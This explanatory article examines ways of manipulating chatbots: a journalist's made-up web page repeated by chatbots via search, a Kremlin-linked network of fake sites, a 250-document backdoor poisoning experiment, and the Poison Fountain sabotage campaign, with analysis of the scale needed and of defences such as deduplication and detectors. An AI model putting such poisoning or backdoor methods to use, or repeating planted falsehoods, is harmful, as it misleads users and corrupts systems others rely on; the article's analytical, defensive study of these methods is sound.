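Fetchers give attackers a quick way to influence a chatbot without changing its training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. He made up everything, including the championship he based the ranking on, and put himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating his claims.

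This is a confirmed effect on answers. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search. Despite the headline, this is not evidence of poisoned training data, because companies do not normally train and release a new model within a day. An operator can remove a false page from search results at once, whereas a model that has learned a falsehood may need further training. Because several services share stored copies of pages between customers, a false page could also keep affecting answers for a day or more after its owner deletes it.

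It was also an easy target because nobody else had written about reporters and hot dogs, and the search found nothing to contradict the page. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

A state-backed campaign can produce far more pages. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes "Project 2026", in which the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency created thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia. The aim was to influence search engines and chatbots and to get propaganda into training data. The entry's summary, which was written by an AI program, also states that the campaign directly influenced what AI systems produced, but this needs confirmation from someone who has tested the chatbots.

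Other people want to damage models as a protest. In October 2025, *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported on the backdoor experiment with 250 poisoned documents. A campaign called Poison Fountain was online by January 2026. It offers corrupted data on both the ordinary web and the anonymous Tor network, and asks website owners to pass it on to crawlers. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, the organisers think regulation will fail and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI development.

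That is a statement of intent, and no published measurement shows that Poison Fountain has changed a model. To show such an effect, researchers would have to test a model with its web search switched off, then compare it with one trained on the same data without the poison. Finding the poison in a crawl would not be enough. Only the developer could easily make the comparison.

The experiment with 250 documents supports the campaign less than its headline suggests. Those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, which a varied supply of errors cannot do. General damage depends on the share of the data that is corrupted. To make up even a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set, the campaign would need 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents as long as those in the experiment. If website owners stored one response and served it to every crawler, deduplication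 would remove most of the copies. Operators can also download as many samples as they like from a public campaign and train a detector on them, as LightShed's developers did with Nightshade.
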